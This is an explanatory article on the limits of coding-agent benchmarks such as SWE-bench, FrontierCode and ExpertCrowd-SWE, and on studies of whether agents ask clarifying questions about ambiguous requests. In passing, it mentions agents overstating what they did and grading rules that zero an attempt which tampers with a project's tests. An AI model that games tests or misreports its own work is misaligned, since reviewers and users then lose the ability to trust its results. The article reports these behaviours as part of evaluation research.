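# Why coding-agent benchmarks miss failures in subjective, cross-document and domain-knowledge tasks

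## How coding benchmarks work and what critics say they leave out

A coding agent is an AI model that works through a programming task in many steps, using tools such as a file editor or a command line. Claude Code, Codex and Cursor are commercial examples. AI developers and their customers usually compare agents using a benchmark, which is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for deciding whether each attempt succeeded. The number in a launch announcement is most often a pass rate, the share of attempts that succeeded under that rule.

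Organisations now give coding agents office work, such as producing or reconciling documents, as well as programming. *Tencent WorkBuddy Bench* (2026), a suite of tests for these agents, includes office tasks for this reason. A manager deciding whether to trust an agent with such work may have little but coding scores to go on. Critics say these scores are a poor guide because they leave out judgement when a request is ambiguous, consistency across many documents, and specialised knowledge, all of which professional work depends on. Others argue that benchmark scores tend to rise together, so an agent that codes well is probably good at much else.

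A benchmark score measures a model together with its harness (some papers call it a scaffold), the software that gives the model its tools and instructions and runs the loop in which it acts. In *Position*, Gorinova, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2026) compared the entries for one model, Claude Opus 4.6, on the public leaderboard of Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks. Its pass rate ranged from 58.0% in one harness to 79.8% in another. The researchers work at Tessl, which has built its own harness and so has an interest in showing that harnesses matter, but they took these figures from the public leaderboard.

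### One task from start to finish

*SWE-bench* (Jimenez, Yang and colleagues, 2023) set the pattern that many coding benchmarks still follow. Its tasks come from repositories, the shared folders where software projects keep their code and its history. Users report bugs or ask for features in short texts called issues. A programmer who has a fix submits it as a pull request, and the project's maintainers merge it if they accept it. Jimenez and colleagues collected about 90,000 pull requests from 12 popular Python projects and selected those that maintainers had merged, that resolved an issue and that changed the project's tests. They then ran the tests before and after applying each fix, and kept the 2,294 tasks in which at least one test went from failing to passing.

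The agent receives the text of the issue, 195 words on average, and a snapshot of the repository from just before the human fix, which averages about 3,000 files. It searches the files, edits some of them, tries out the code and stops. Its output is a patch, a list of lines to add and remove. The benchmark's own software then takes over:

1. It restores a clean copy of the snapshot and installs the program.
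2. It adds the hidden tests, which come from the human programmer's pull request and which the agent never sees.
3. It applies the agent's patch. If the patch does not fit the files, the software tries to repair its formatting, and a second failure scores zero.
4. It runs the tests and records each one as a pass or a fail.
5. It checks the record against two lists. Every test on both lists must pass, and a test missing from the record counts as a fail.

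Fail-to-pass tests fail on the snapshot and pass once the human fix is in place, so they check the requested change. Pass-to-pass tests pass both before and after the fix, so they check that existing behaviour still works. The median SWE-bench task has one fail-to-pass test and 51 pass-to-pass tests.

Suppose a program splits restaurant bills by converting the total to cents, dividing it by the number of diners and rounding down. A user complains that when three people split a bill of 10.00, each pays 3.33 and a cent goes missing. The fail-to-pass test checks that the three shares add up to 1,000 cents. One pass-to-pass test checks that four diners pay 250 cents each, and another that a bill for zero diners produces an error message. Four possible responses fare as follows.

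| What the agent does | Three shares add up to 1,000 | Four diners pay 250 each | Zero diners gives an error | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Leaves the code alone | fail (999) | pass | pass | fail |
| Rounds every share up | fail (1,002) | pass | pass | fail |
| Gives the spare cent to the first diner | pass | pass | pass | pass |
| Rewrites the function and forgets the case of zero diners | pass | pass | fail | fail |

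There is no partial credit, so the rewrite in the bottom row scores the same as doing nothing, even though it fixes the bug the user reported.

The benchmark's score is the percentage of tasks a model passes. In the original 2023 experiments, the best model resolved 1.96% of them. By February 2026, the best result on SWE-bench Verified, a subset of 500 tasks screened by software engineers, was 80.9%, according to OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026). OpenAI then stopped reporting Verified scores because many of the tests it audited rejected correct code and some of the solutions had appeared in models' training data.

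### Three kinds of task

The passing patch in the restaurant example gives the spare cent to the first diner. A patch that gave it to the last diner would also pass, as would one that left a statement in the user manual that all shares are equal, because the hidden tests don't check who gets the cent or whether the manual is accurate. Critics think that much of professional work consists of details like these, and they have in mind subjective, cross-document and domain-knowledge tasks.

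In a subjective task, the right result depends on judgement, often because the request leaves out something the worker needs to know. For example, a friend asked to make a wedding speech a bit warmer has to work out which jokes the couple would mind.

A cross-document task requires facts, figures or terms to agree in every document where they appear. When a school moves a trip from Thursday to Friday, the letter to parents, the coach booking and the kitchen's lunch order all have to change. Each document can look fine by itself even if it contradicts the others.

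A domain-knowledge task depends on facts, rules or professional practices that a specialist knows but the request does not include. For example, if a landlord asks for a tenancy agreement with a deposit of three months' rent, a housing lawyer would know whether local law allows a deposit that large.

A single task can be subjective, involve several documents and require domain knowledge, even in software. In a bill-splitting program, for example, which diner pays the odd cent is a matter of judgement, the manual is a second document that should match the code, and if the bill includes sales tax, an accountant may know a rounding rule that isn't in the issue.

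For *AlphaEval*, Lu, Xu and colleagues (2026) worked with seven companies to build 94 tasks from work the companies wanted done. In one, an agent had to pick six of 24 applicants for interview, partly on criteria such as a passion for new technology. Agents writing investment reports put the size of a market at $50 billion in one section and at $80 billion two pages later. In clinical-trial work, agents confused a "protocol deviation", which is minor, with a "protocol violation", which may mean that a participant has to leave the study. Lu and colleagues call such failures invisible to coding benchmarks.

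### The critics' argument

Spelled out, the argument has four premises and a conclusion.

1. A benchmark of the SWE-bench kind awards a pass when the agent's code passes its tests, and for nothing else.
2. Such tests need a task whose right answer somebody could settle in advance and express as a program.
3. Much professional work depends on judgement about an ambiguous request, on agreement between documents or on specialist knowledge, and the tests in these benchmarks seldom touch any of these.
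4. An agent can therefore be weak in all three respects and lose no points.

Conclusion: a high coding score does not show that an agent can do such work.

The claim about tests is true of SWE-bench and its close descendants, but no longer of every coding benchmark. *sudo L7* (2026) grades coding agents partly by gating criteria, which are written requirements. An agent that misses even one fails the whole attempt. More than half of the criteria concern something other than whether the code works, so an agent with working code can still fail for not flagging a risk or for overstating what it has done.

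Benchmark designers deliberately exclude ambiguity. Anthropic's guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* recommends tasks on which two experts would independently reach the same verdict, and warns that ambiguous tasks add noise to the score. SWE-bench partly meets this standard because, as Gorinova and colleagues point out, every task comes with a clearly filed issue and a cleanly merged fix. Lu and colleagues report that, in their experience, spelling out everything in a business task removes what made it hard. Clearly specified tasks therefore make a score easier to trust, but as a measure of a narrower ability.

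The gap between coding benchmarks and professional work is easy to overstate. SWE-bench samples some specialist knowledge, since 95 of its tasks come from an astronomy library and 386 from a system for symbolic algebra, although a fix to the astronomy library may not require any astronomy. Programs can also check some specialist work. Lu and colleagues automatically test whether an agent's purchases satisfy the buyer's constraints in procurement tasks, and they verify the dates of clinical visits numerically. Coding benchmarks leave out such tasks because they draw their tasks from software repositories, not because a program couldn't check the results.

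The conclusion has a weak and a strong form. The weak form is that coding scores provide no direct evidence about subjective, cross-document and domain-knowledge tasks, so anyone who wants such evidence must collect it separately. The strong form is that people who use coding scores to predict performance on those tasks will either expect too much of an agent or choose the wrong one.

The four premises support only the weak form. A spelling test contains no arithmetic, yet a teacher who had only the spelling marks might still guess fairly well which pupils can add, because the same pupils tend to do well at both. To support the strong form, critics also need the empirical premise that agents' coding results do not reliably predict their results on the other tasks.

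*AlphaEval* gives only limited support for that claim. Claude Code running Opus 4.6 scored 70.95 out of 100 on software tasks and 35.91 on screening job applicants, but it scored 83.35 on procurement. The software and screening scores also can't be compared directly, because software points come from a program that clicks through the finished app, while screening points depend on agreement with the shortlist a company actually drew up.

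Rankings avoid part of this problem, since they compare agents on the same tasks. Among the six models that Lu and colleagues ran in Claude Code, Opus 4.6 came first in all six fields of work, as one would expect if ability were general. The order of the other five varied by field. GLM-5, from Zhipu AI, came fifth in software and second in procurement. With only 11 software tasks and a single run for most agents, a difference of one or two places means little. Lu and colleagues do not compare these results with the same agents' scores on SWE-bench or its successors, so the word "invisible" is based on what the tasks require.

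### What the benchmarks claim to measure

Psychologists faced a version of this dispute long before coding agents existed, when they tried to measure things like personality that nobody can observe directly. A construct is the ability or trait that a test is designed to measure, and construct validity is how well the test's score reflects it. *Unified validity and threats*, a textbook chapter, treats validity as a matter of degree and describes one of the main ways to fall short, construct underrepresentation, in which a test leaves out important parts of what it is meant to measure. A driving test held entirely in an empty car park would be an example, because even if the examiner marked every manoeuvre fairly, the result wouldn't show how well the driver handles traffic.

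Content validity and predictive validity are the kinds of evidence that matter most for coding scores. *Measuring what Matters* (2025), a study of language model benchmarks, defines content validity as whether the tasks represent all the important aspects of the thing measured. Predictive validity is whether scores forecast related outcomes. The weak form of the critics' argument is that benchmark tasks leave out important aspects of coding work, and the strong form is that the scores don't reliably predict related outcomes.

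Berndt, Ralph and colleagues (2026), in *Construct Validity of Coding Benchmarks for LLM-based Agentic Coding Tools*, applied these ideas to the benchmarks that AI developers now use. They took nine from the reports published with Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon, the newest leading models in October 2026. For each benchmark, they checked the original publication to find what ability it was supposed to measure and by what metric. They dropped FrontierSWE from this part of the study because its launch post gave too little information. The other eight are described below.

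| Benchmark | Tasks | Ability targeted | Metric |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSWE | 113, written from scratch, in five programming languages | Software engineering (stated) | Pass rate |
| FrontierCode | 150, written by the maintainers of 36 repositories | Coding (inferred) | Pass rate; weighted rubric score |
| SWE-Atlas | 284, covering questions about code, test writing and restructuring | Software engineering (inferred) | Pass rate; rubric pass rate |
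| SWE-bench Multilingual | 300 issues in nine programming languages | Software engineering (stated) | Pass rate |
| SWE-bench Multimodal | 619, with images or video, from 17 JavaScript libraries | Bug fixing (inferred) | Pass rate |
| SWE-bench Pro | 1,865 from 41 repositories | Software development (inferred) | Pass rate |
| Terminal-Bench | 66 command-line tasks | Command-line use (inferred) | Pass rate |
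| Vibe Code Bench | 100 specifications for web applications | Web development (inferred) | Share of user workflows that succeed |

Only two of the eight publications explicitly state the construct their benchmark is meant to measure. Berndt and colleagues inferred a label for the other six from how the designers present their tasks, and they caution that these labels are their own interpretation. Seven of the eight report a pass rate. The exception, Vibe Code Bench, tests each finished application with an automated browser and counts a workflow as successful if at least 90% of its steps work.

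FrontierCode and SWE-Atlas go furthest beyond tests. Both add a rubric, a list of written criteria applied one by one, and use an AI model to grade criteria that a program cannot easily check. FrontierCode's criteria include keeping to the scope of the request and following the project's conventions, and failing any blocking criterion sets the rubric score to zero. SWE-Atlas also includes some underspecified requests. The frontier benchmarks of late 2026 therefore test a little of what critics find missing, at least for software work.

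Berndt and colleagues worry most that benchmarks with broad labels provide only narrow evidence of what an agent can do. An agent that turns a description into code that passes tests has shown that it can implement, but not necessarily that it can understand requirements, design a system, review other people's code or maintain existing code. It is also hard to tell what a given score covers. Of the seven benchmarks with enough public data to check, four record the programming language of each task and two record its difficulty. SWE-bench Pro labels its tasks by the knowledge they involve, but its categories, such as database knowledge, are kinds of programming knowledge.

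Benchmarks that describe their tasks the same way can still test different things. Shayanfar, Gallaba and Hassan (2026), in *Choosing Coding-Agent Benchmarks for Practice*, compared 2,487 tasks from five benchmarks by how widely the reference solution spreads across the repository, how much of it is new code, and how central the affected code is. Every pair of benchmarks differed on at least two of these measures. Three of the five describe their tasks as implementing features, but one of those three gives the agent the names of the functions to write and another gives no such hints.

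These problems aren't limited to coding. *The Benchmark Trap* (2026) cites a review by Bean and colleagues of 445 language-model benchmarks, more than half of which either used a contested definition of what they measured or gave no definition.

Berndt and colleagues nonetheless do not call any benchmark invalid. They recorded the claims, metrics and task descriptions in the publications, but did not audit how the designers had checked their scores, so they may well have missed evidence of validity. They also did not test statistically whether different scores reflect one underlying ability. A benchmark that reports only a pass rate may still cover varied tasks. They ask readers to treat a result on SWE-bench Pro as evidence about producing repository changes from issue descriptions, and to bring further evidence before treating it as a measure of software engineering in general.

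Their criticism also covers only software, so it gives limited support to the critics' broader case. Construct underrepresentation is a fair criticism of a benchmark presented as a measure of software engineering if its tasks omit ambiguous requests or manuals that have to match the code, but a benchmark for bug fixing doesn't need to include screening job applicants. If a buyer treats a coding score as a sign of competence in clinical or legal work, any mistake is in the buyer's inference, and measuring its size would require data on the same agents doing both coding and that other work.

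## Code that passes its tests and is still rejected

Coding scores can mislead even about software. The gap between passing tests and acceptable work is easier to measure in software than in clinical or legal work, because researchers can run tests on code and then show the same code to a reviewer. METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI agents can do, did this in its August 2025 *Research Update* with the work of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from earlier that year.

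### What reviewers made of passing code

METR took 18 tasks from two large open-source projects, 15 of them from a JavaScript library. The projects' maintainers had spent between 20 minutes and four hours on each task, and 1.3 hours on average. One task was to write a function that cuts text only between visible characters, so that a family emoji, which a computer stores as several characters, stays whole.

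The agent's code passed the maintainers' tests in 38% of attempts. METR's researchers read 15 of the changes and judged that none was fit to merge without more work. Only four of those 15 had passed the maintainers' tests, so the finding about passing code is based on those four alone. All four lacked adequate tests of their own, three had poor documentation, three had formatting or similar faults, and two had other weaknesses, such as verbose or brittle code. The main function was wrong in one of the four, although it had passed every test.

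The researchers estimated that a person would need 26 minutes on average to make a passing change ready to merge, about a third of the time the maintainers had taken to complete a whole task. METR calls these estimates very rough. The reviewers did not maintain the projects, and the two projects have higher standards for documentation and testing than much other software.

For METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (March 2026), four active maintainers, who decide what gets merged, reviewed 296 AI-written changes, most of which had passed the benchmark's tests. The maintainers came from three of the 12 projects in SWE-bench Verified. The changes addressed 95 of the benchmark's 500 issues and came from five models dating from mid-2024 to September 2025. For each change, the maintainers said whether they would accept it or ask for revisions, and why.

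METR also included 47 human fixes that the projects had merged years before, and didn't tell the maintainers who or what had written any of the changes. The maintainers accepted only 68% of these fixes. Since reviewers may reject even good work, METR divided each model's acceptance rate by 68%. A model with a 34% acceptance rate would therefore get an adjusted score of 50%.

After this adjustment, the models' acceptance rates were still 24 percentage points below their pass rates on average, and the maintainers would not have merged about half of the changes that passed the tests. Without the adjustment, the gap was 35 points. The maintainers rejected some changes because they broke other code or did not solve the reported problem, and others for poor quality, such as ignoring the project's standards.

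The study's findings could also affect which model a buyer chooses. GPT-5 had 61 passing changes in the sample and Claude Opus 4 had 60, so they did about equally well on the tests, but METR found GPT-5 substantially weaker on code quality than the Claude models. Within software, this partly supports the strong form of the critics' argument.

The size of the gap is less certain than its existence. It ranged from 18 points in one project to 43 in another, where a single maintainer did all the reviewing. Unlike in normal work, the maintainers had no automated checks, which may have made them more cautious, but METR told them to ignore missing tests, which favoured the agents. Agents had one attempt each, whereas human contributors usually revise their code after getting comments. METR thinks better instructions could fix many of the faults, and does not claim that the models were incapable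 of writing acceptable code. All five models are more than a year old, so the figure of one half may not hold for current ones.

### How tests reject good code and accept bad code

A test suite can reject a valid solution or accept an incomplete one, and both errors could occur with the bill-splitting program described earlier. If the hidden test calls a function named `share_in_cents`, which doesn't appear in the user's complaint, a correct patch that gives its function another name will fail. A patch that adds one cent to the first diner's share whenever the shares fall short will pass, because the tested bill, 10.00 split among three people, leaves exactly one cent over. A bill of 20.00 leaves two cents over, so the program still loses one, but no test covers that bill.

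An agent's score is too low when tests reject valid work and too high when they accept incomplete work. Only the second error supports the complaint that scores overstate agents' ability.

The audit that led OpenAI to drop SWE-bench Verified in February 2026 mostly found tests that were too demanding. OpenAI selected 138 problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts, and at least six software engineers reviewed each one. They found serious flaws in the tests or descriptions of 59.4% of the problems.

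In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests required details of a particular implementation. One task was to make a diagram-drawing tool show the types of variables. The tests import a function called `get_annotation`, which isn't mentioned in the issue, so a working solution without a function of that name fails before any test runs. In another 18.8%, the tests checked behaviour that wasn't in the description. One such task came from a pull request that fixed three bugs in an algebra library, but the agent received the report of only one.

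These percentages do not apply to the whole benchmark, because OpenAI chose problems that a model had struggled with, and flawed tests can make a model struggle. OpenAI found 82 flawed problems, so at least 16% of the full 500 are faulty, which is more than the 5% to 10% estimated by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. METR's maintainers, by contrast, reviewed failed changes for 27 issues and found valid code for only one, although METR had not picked those changes at random.

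Tests that require details missing from the task description also favor models that remember those details. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had identified as almost impossible. In one of them, the tests required a parameter called `edit_only` that the description did not explicitly ask for. In its written reasoning, the model recalled that a later version of the software had introduced this parameter.

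OpenAI recommended that developers switch to SWE-bench Pro, then retracted the advice in July after a second audit. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's tasks are broken. An automated filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks. AI agents then investigated them, and a researcher who reviewed the agents' findings judged 200 to be broken. Software engineers, with five assigned to each task they reviewed, judged 249 to be broken.

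This audit found errors of both kinds. For 9.4% of the public tasks, the engineers complained most often that the tests checked too little, so an incomplete fix could pass. The agents found the same fault in 4.1%. The best pass rate on the public tasks had reached 80.3%, so the leading model must have passed some of the tasks OpenAI calls broken. A broken task can therefore raise a score as well as lower it.

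Repairing all these tests would make the scores more accurate, but clumsy code that worked would still pass.

### Grading code as a maintainer would

Cognition, the company behind the coding agent Devin, built FrontierCode to measure whether a maintainer would merge an agent's work. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) reports that more than 20 maintainers spent over 40 hours on each task and turned anything that would make them refuse a change into a gating criterion, which Cognition calls a blocker.

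Some of the checks address faults that METR had found. The benchmark runs the agent's own tests on the original code, with the bug still in place. The tests must fail, because a test that passes on broken code would not have caught the bug. Another check limits which files the agent may change and how many lines it may add. An AI model judges readability and style, so those results also depend on how reliable the model is as a grader.

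Another AI model can adapt the hidden tests to the function names and error messages the agent chose, so that valid solutions aren't rejected. Each task's author also tries to get a deliberately incomplete solution accepted, and then a valid but unusual one rejected. Lu, Pan and colleagues report that FrontierCode's rate of wrongly accepted solutions is 81% lower than SWE-bench Pro's, although elsewhere in their post the 81% covers both wrongly accepted and wrongly rejected solutions.

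One of their tasks shows why a maintainer may object to code that works. The agent has to create a single function for printing warnings and use it throughout a program. When a warning ran over several lines, Claude Opus 4.8 used the new function for the first line and sent the rest straight to the error output. A user would see the same text either way. But if a programmer later changed the function so that warnings went to a file, only the first line of each warning would go there. The attempt failed a blocker and scored zero.

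That blocker is one maintainer's judgement, and another might have accepted the code. METR's reviewers rejected about a third of the human fixes that their own projects had accepted.

Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), released in October, has 43% more blockers per task than its predecessor and draws on 55% more repositories. It also puts more weight on what Cognition calls thoroughness, which means meeting unstated requirements that an agent can infer from the request and the existing code. For example, if a user reports a bug in one part of a program and a parallel part has the same bug, the agent should fix both.

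Vrdoljak, Singh and colleagues at Toptal, a company with a network of freelance specialists, took a different approach to near misses. Vrdoljak, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *ExpertCrowd-SWE*, present 100 tasks written by engineers who know the codebases well. The requests are short, with a median of 148 words, but the median reference solution changes 471 lines. Each task has a list of weighted criteria, and the weights add up to 1. If *w* is the weight of a criterion and *c* is the agent's result on it, from 0 to 1, the basic score is the sum of *w* × *c* over all the criteria. Two further rules can reduce it:

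- If the agent misses an essential requirement, the score cannot exceed a cap set for that task, for example 0.60.
- If the agent breaks a condition that no maintainer would bargain over, such as leaving the project's own tests untouched, the score is zero.

Missing an essential requirement caps an attempt's score at 0.60, and tampering with the project's tests reduces it to zero. For example, an attempt that earns 0.85 on its criteria keeps that score if it meets every requirement, but drops to 0.60 if it misses an essential one. An attempt that earns only 0.45 stays at 0.45 even if it misses an essential requirement.

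Partial credit helps separate weaker models. Four of the seven models that Vrdoljak and colleagues tested earned full credit on only 1% to 4% of their attempts, so a simple pass rate would have put all four near the bottom. Their partial-credit scores range from 32.2% to 40.0%. But a score of 67% is easy to misread as meaning that the model completed 67% of tasks properly.

Three models appear in both Cognition's October results and those of Vrdoljak and colleagues:

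| Model | FrontierCode 1.1 score | FrontierCode 2.0 score | ExpertCrowd-SWE score | ExpertCrowd-SWE attempts with full credit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54.6% | 45.5% | 67.3% | 26.6% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 53.3% | 42.8% | 63.7% | 23.4% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 43.9% | 19.3% | 32.5% | 3.0% |

Opus 5.5 led both benchmarks, although its lead over GPT-6 Astra on ExpertCrowd-SWE was not statistically significant. In November, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reported that Fable 5.2 scored 49.1% on FrontierCode 2.0.

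The right-hand column is the most relevant for someone who wants to use an agent's work without changes. In that column, even the best model earned full credit on only about a quarter of its attempts. The true rate may be a little lower, because Vrdoljak and colleagues excluded and reran attempts that hit a limit on steps or output, including 27 by Opus 5.5, and a customer would probably count those as failures.

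The same three models scored nearly the same on DeepSWE, which passes or fails code based on its behavior. Their scores were all between 71.4% and 72.3%. But DeepSeek V4.1 Flash is more than 20 points behind the other two on FrontierCode 2.0, and more than 30 points behind them on ExpertCrowd-SWE.

The ExpertCrowd-SWE results suggest that the maintainers' standards are not the main reason for this difference. The caps and zero scores affected about one attempt in ten and lowered each model's score by 1.1 to 3.7 points. Removing them would not change the ranking. Nearly all the remaining credit depends on programs that check what the code does, since criteria judged by an AI model carry less than 1% of the total weight. Vrdoljak and colleagues also chose their final tasks for being difficult for current models. Most of the gap on their benchmark therefore seems to come from harder tasks and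 more detailed tests. FrontierCode 2.0 made the tasks larger and the grading stricter at the same time, so either change could explain its lower scores.

The rules can still decide the score on individual tasks. On a task about cancelling jobs in a queue, Opus 5.5 scored zero on all five attempts, while DeepSeek V4.1 Flash averaged 75.6%. Vrdoljak and colleagues call this their clearest case of behaviour that grading by tests alone would have rewarded.

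### Are coding benchmarks correcting themselves?

A defender of coding benchmarks could reply that the field is already fixing its mistakes, and there is good evidence for this from 2026. OpenAI audited two benchmarks it had promoted and abandoned both. Lu, Pan and colleagues cite METR's findings among their reasons for building FrontierCode. ExpertCrowd-SWE appeared within months of OpenAI's call for tasks written by experienced developers.

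The corrections take a lot of work, however, and can themselves need correcting. OpenAI took about five months to withdraw its recommendation of SWE-bench Pro. Cognition keeps FrontierCode's tasks private to keep them out of training data, but this makes it hard for outsiders to audit them as OpenAI audited SWE-bench Pro. Vrdoljak and colleagues compromise by publishing 24 of their 100 tasks, with graders.

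The new benchmark designs reward more than passing tests. On FrontierCode, an agent can also fail on matters of professional judgement, under standards that the projects' own maintainers set.

Vrdoljak and colleagues allow tasks that depend on unwritten conventions an agent could discover in the repository, but forbid tasks that depend on facts found nowhere in it. OpenAI's auditors likewise counted a task as broken if its tests enforced a requirement that nobody could reasonably infer. Both rules are fair to the agent, because it cannot find out what the author had in mind. At work, though, a person missing such a fact would ask for it, and a benchmark without such tasks cannot show whether an agent would realise it needs to ask. *sudo L7* comes closer to testing this with its criteria for flagging risks.

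The new benchmarks are also limited to software. An agent can often learn a project's conventions from the surrounding code, but it won't find the legal limit on rental deposits in a repository. Vrdoljak and colleagues plan to extend their method to other professions, starting with management consulting.

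## Judgement when the request is ambiguous

People call a task subjective for two reasons. Sometimes the person making the request wants something definite but hasn't said what. The friend editing the wedding speech doesn't know which jokes the couple would mind, but can find out by asking. In other cases, competent people would disagree even if they knew everything relevant. Two good speakers who knew the couple equally well might still differ over whether to end with a joke or a toast.

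An agent can discover an unstated intention by asking or investigating, and a benchmark can check whether it succeeded. But when competent people disagree, there is no single right answer, so a test that accepts only one measures agreement with its author. Most coding benchmarks avoid both cases, partly by leaving out ambiguous tasks and partly through the way hidden tests work.

### How benchmark designers remove ambiguity

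SWE-bench uses issues as users wrote them, and many are vague. According to OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024), 93 software developers screened 1,699 of the original tasks for the Verified subset. Three developers rated each task from 0 to 3 on how much the issue left out and on how likely the tests were to reject valid solutions. OpenAI used the most severe of the three ratings and discarded any task with a 2 or 3 on either scale.

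The developers flagged 38.3% of the tasks as underspecified, meaning the issue left out information needed to determine the right result, and 61.1% as having unfair tests. With other faults included, OpenAI discarded 68.3% of the tasks. It acknowledges this was probably too strict, because one developer's objection was enough to remove a task.

One of the original tasks illustrates OpenAI's concern. A user of scikit-learn, a machine-learning library, noticed that a function accepted a setting called `copy` and then ignored it, and asked whether they had missed something. A programmer could make the setting work or retire it. The hidden test passes only if the code warns that the setting is unused and will be removed, in the exact words the maintainers chose after a discussion the agent can't see.

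That task is subjective in both senses. An agent can't tell from the user's message whether the behaviour was a mistake, though the maintainers could have explained this, and other competent maintainers might have decided to make the setting work. Removing such tasks is fair to agents, and GPT-4o's best score rose from 16% on the original SWE-bench to 33.2% on Verified. But Epoch AI points out that screening leaves a somewhat biased sample of real programming, with clear issues and unambiguous solutions.

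SWE-bench Pro instead fills the gaps with lists of requirements that describe details of the human solution. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a post on the forum LessWrong, criticises these lists for often going far beyond what an agent needs to pass the tests.

Even when a task that remains after screening leaves room for disagreement, passing its hidden tests doesn't show that the agent chose sensibly. The tests either ignore the choice, as with the odd cent in the restaurant bill, or require the original programmer's answer.

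Some coding benchmarks deliberately include ambiguous requests. FrontierCode leaves agents to infer some of what the maintainer wants. CursorBench takes its tasks from real sessions in the Cursor code editor, and Epoch AI describes them as ambiguous by design.

### What happens when researchers put the ambiguity back

Researchers can measure how much ambiguity hurts an agent's performance by taking a clear task, deleting information from the request and letting the agent ask for it. They know what the user wanted because they have the original request, and they can still grade the result with the original tests.

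In *Ambig-SWE*, Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues (2025) used an AI model to rewrite all 500 issues in SWE-bench Verified as summaries that described the general problem but left out the details needed to solve it. Agents received the full issue, the summary alone, or the summary and a chance to question a simulated user. Another AI model played the user. It had the full issue and answered "I don't have that information" when a question went beyond it.

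Asking questions raised success rates by up to 74% compared with the summary alone. Claude Sonnet 4 reached 89% of the success rate it had with full issues, while Llama 3.1 70B, an older open model, reached only 54% of its own. However, the agents in this experiment were told that the user was holding back useful details and that they should ask for them.

In a separate experiment, the researchers mixed full issues with summaries and let the agents decide whether to ask questions. When told only to ask if anything was unclear, Sonnet 4 failed to ask questions on 44% of the summaries and its predecessor, Sonnet 3.5, on 81%. Qwen 3 Coder never asked, even when told that its success depended on having all the details.

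Stronger encouragement to ask questions helped some models tell the two kinds of issue apart. Sonnet 4 then asked about all but 18% of the summaries and asked needless questions about only 3% of the full issues. Llama 3.1 just asked more often, and with moderate encouragement it questioned the user about 95% of the full issues.

The summaries were vaguer than most real underspecified issues, which often include an error message or a piece of code. The models are also all at least a year old. Two 2026 studies used newer models and looked more closely at the questions.

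*Asking What Matters* (Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig, 2026) found that asking more questions did not reliably help, partly because users can't answer some of them. A user can copy out an error message but probably doesn't know in what order a program's internal components run. The researchers trained a small model to ask about missing details that a user was likely to know. A coding agent solved 36.8% of 250 underspecified issues after an average of 3.0 questions from this model, compared with 35.6% after an average of 5.1 questions from GPT-5. When the researchers dropped the part of the training that rewarded answerable questions, the success rate fell to 24.4%, close to the 22.4% the agent achieved with no questions.

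The other study, *SWE-Clar* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026), based 100 tasks on real jobs from Upwork, a freelance platform that employs several of the researchers. Each client had paid at least $4,000. The agent starts with an incomplete request and questions a simulated client for as long as it chooses, then builds the software without further help. The best of the nine models, GPT-6 Astra, passed every test on 67% of the tasks.

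In *LHAW* (2026), Pu, Lee and colleagues deleted details from tasks in three benchmarks, including SWE-bench Pro, and let the agents decide whether to ask for them. The table shows how deleting details and asking questions affected the agents' success in three of these studies.

| Study | Model | Complete request | Details missing, no questions | Details missing, questions allowed | Runs in which it asked |
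| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig | Seed OSS 36B, with questions by GPT-5 | 41.6% | 22.4% | 35.6% | Instructed to ask |
| Li and colleagues | GPT-5.6 Luna | 75% | 6% | 49% | Instructed to ask |
| Li and colleagues | GLM-5.3 Flash | 71% | 5% | 39% | Instructed to ask |
| Pu and colleagues, SWE-bench Pro | GPT-5.2 | 88% | 69% | 91% | 81% |
| Pu and colleagues, SWE-bench Pro | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 96% | 79% | 79% | 11% |
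| Pu and colleagues, SWE-bench Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | 87% | 73% | 72% | 0% |

Percentages from different studies aren't comparable, because the tasks differ and Pu and colleagues count a task as solved if any of three attempts succeeds. Within each study, though, missing details always lowered the success rate, and agents that asked questions recovered much of that loss.

The losses in the bottom three rows are smaller because agents could sometimes work out the missing detail. When Pu and colleagues ran agents on every altered task to see whether the deletion mattered, the agents did this reliably in 35 of the 100 SWE-bench Pro variants. Sonnet 4.5 seldom asked questions and still did better than the other models did without them. An agent that doesn't ask may therefore have investigated well or just guessed.

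Agents sometimes misunderstand the answers they get. Li and colleagues gave a separate copy of each agent a quiz on what the client wanted. The agents got 2.8% to 6.4% of requirements wrong, depending on the model, among those that were missing from the original request but that the client had fully explained. These misunderstandings are too rare to explain most of the failures. GPT-5.6 Luna failed a quarter of the tasks even with complete requirements, so some tasks were simply hard to program.

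### Knowing when to ask

An agent can waste hours of work by guessing wrong or by constantly interrupting its user. Agents seem to adjust to how busy the user is. Sonnet 4.5 asked 266 questions over 300 runs when Pu and colleagues told it that the user was waiting to help. It asked 124 when they told it that the user was a busy executive, and those questions improved its results less.

Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026), in *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, tried to measure whether agents ask questions at the right moments. They built 300 tasks, half from SWE-bench Pro and half from a benchmark of database queries, and withheld three to five necessary pieces of information from each. In one task, the agent has to count "quick" pit stops in motor racing without a definition of "quick". Many of the gaps become apparent only once the agent starts work. On the database tasks, Claude Opus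 4.6 asked about 61% of the gaps when it could explore the database and about 11% when it had only the task description.

Their measure, Ask-F1, combines two quantities. Precision, *P*, is the share of the agent's questions that concern a real gap. Recall, *R*, is the share of the gaps that its questions resolve. The score is

Ask-F1 = 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*).

The score is low if either quantity is low. An agent that resolves four out of five gaps has 80% recall, but if it asks 50 questions to do so and only 8% are relevant, its Ask-F1 is 14.5%.

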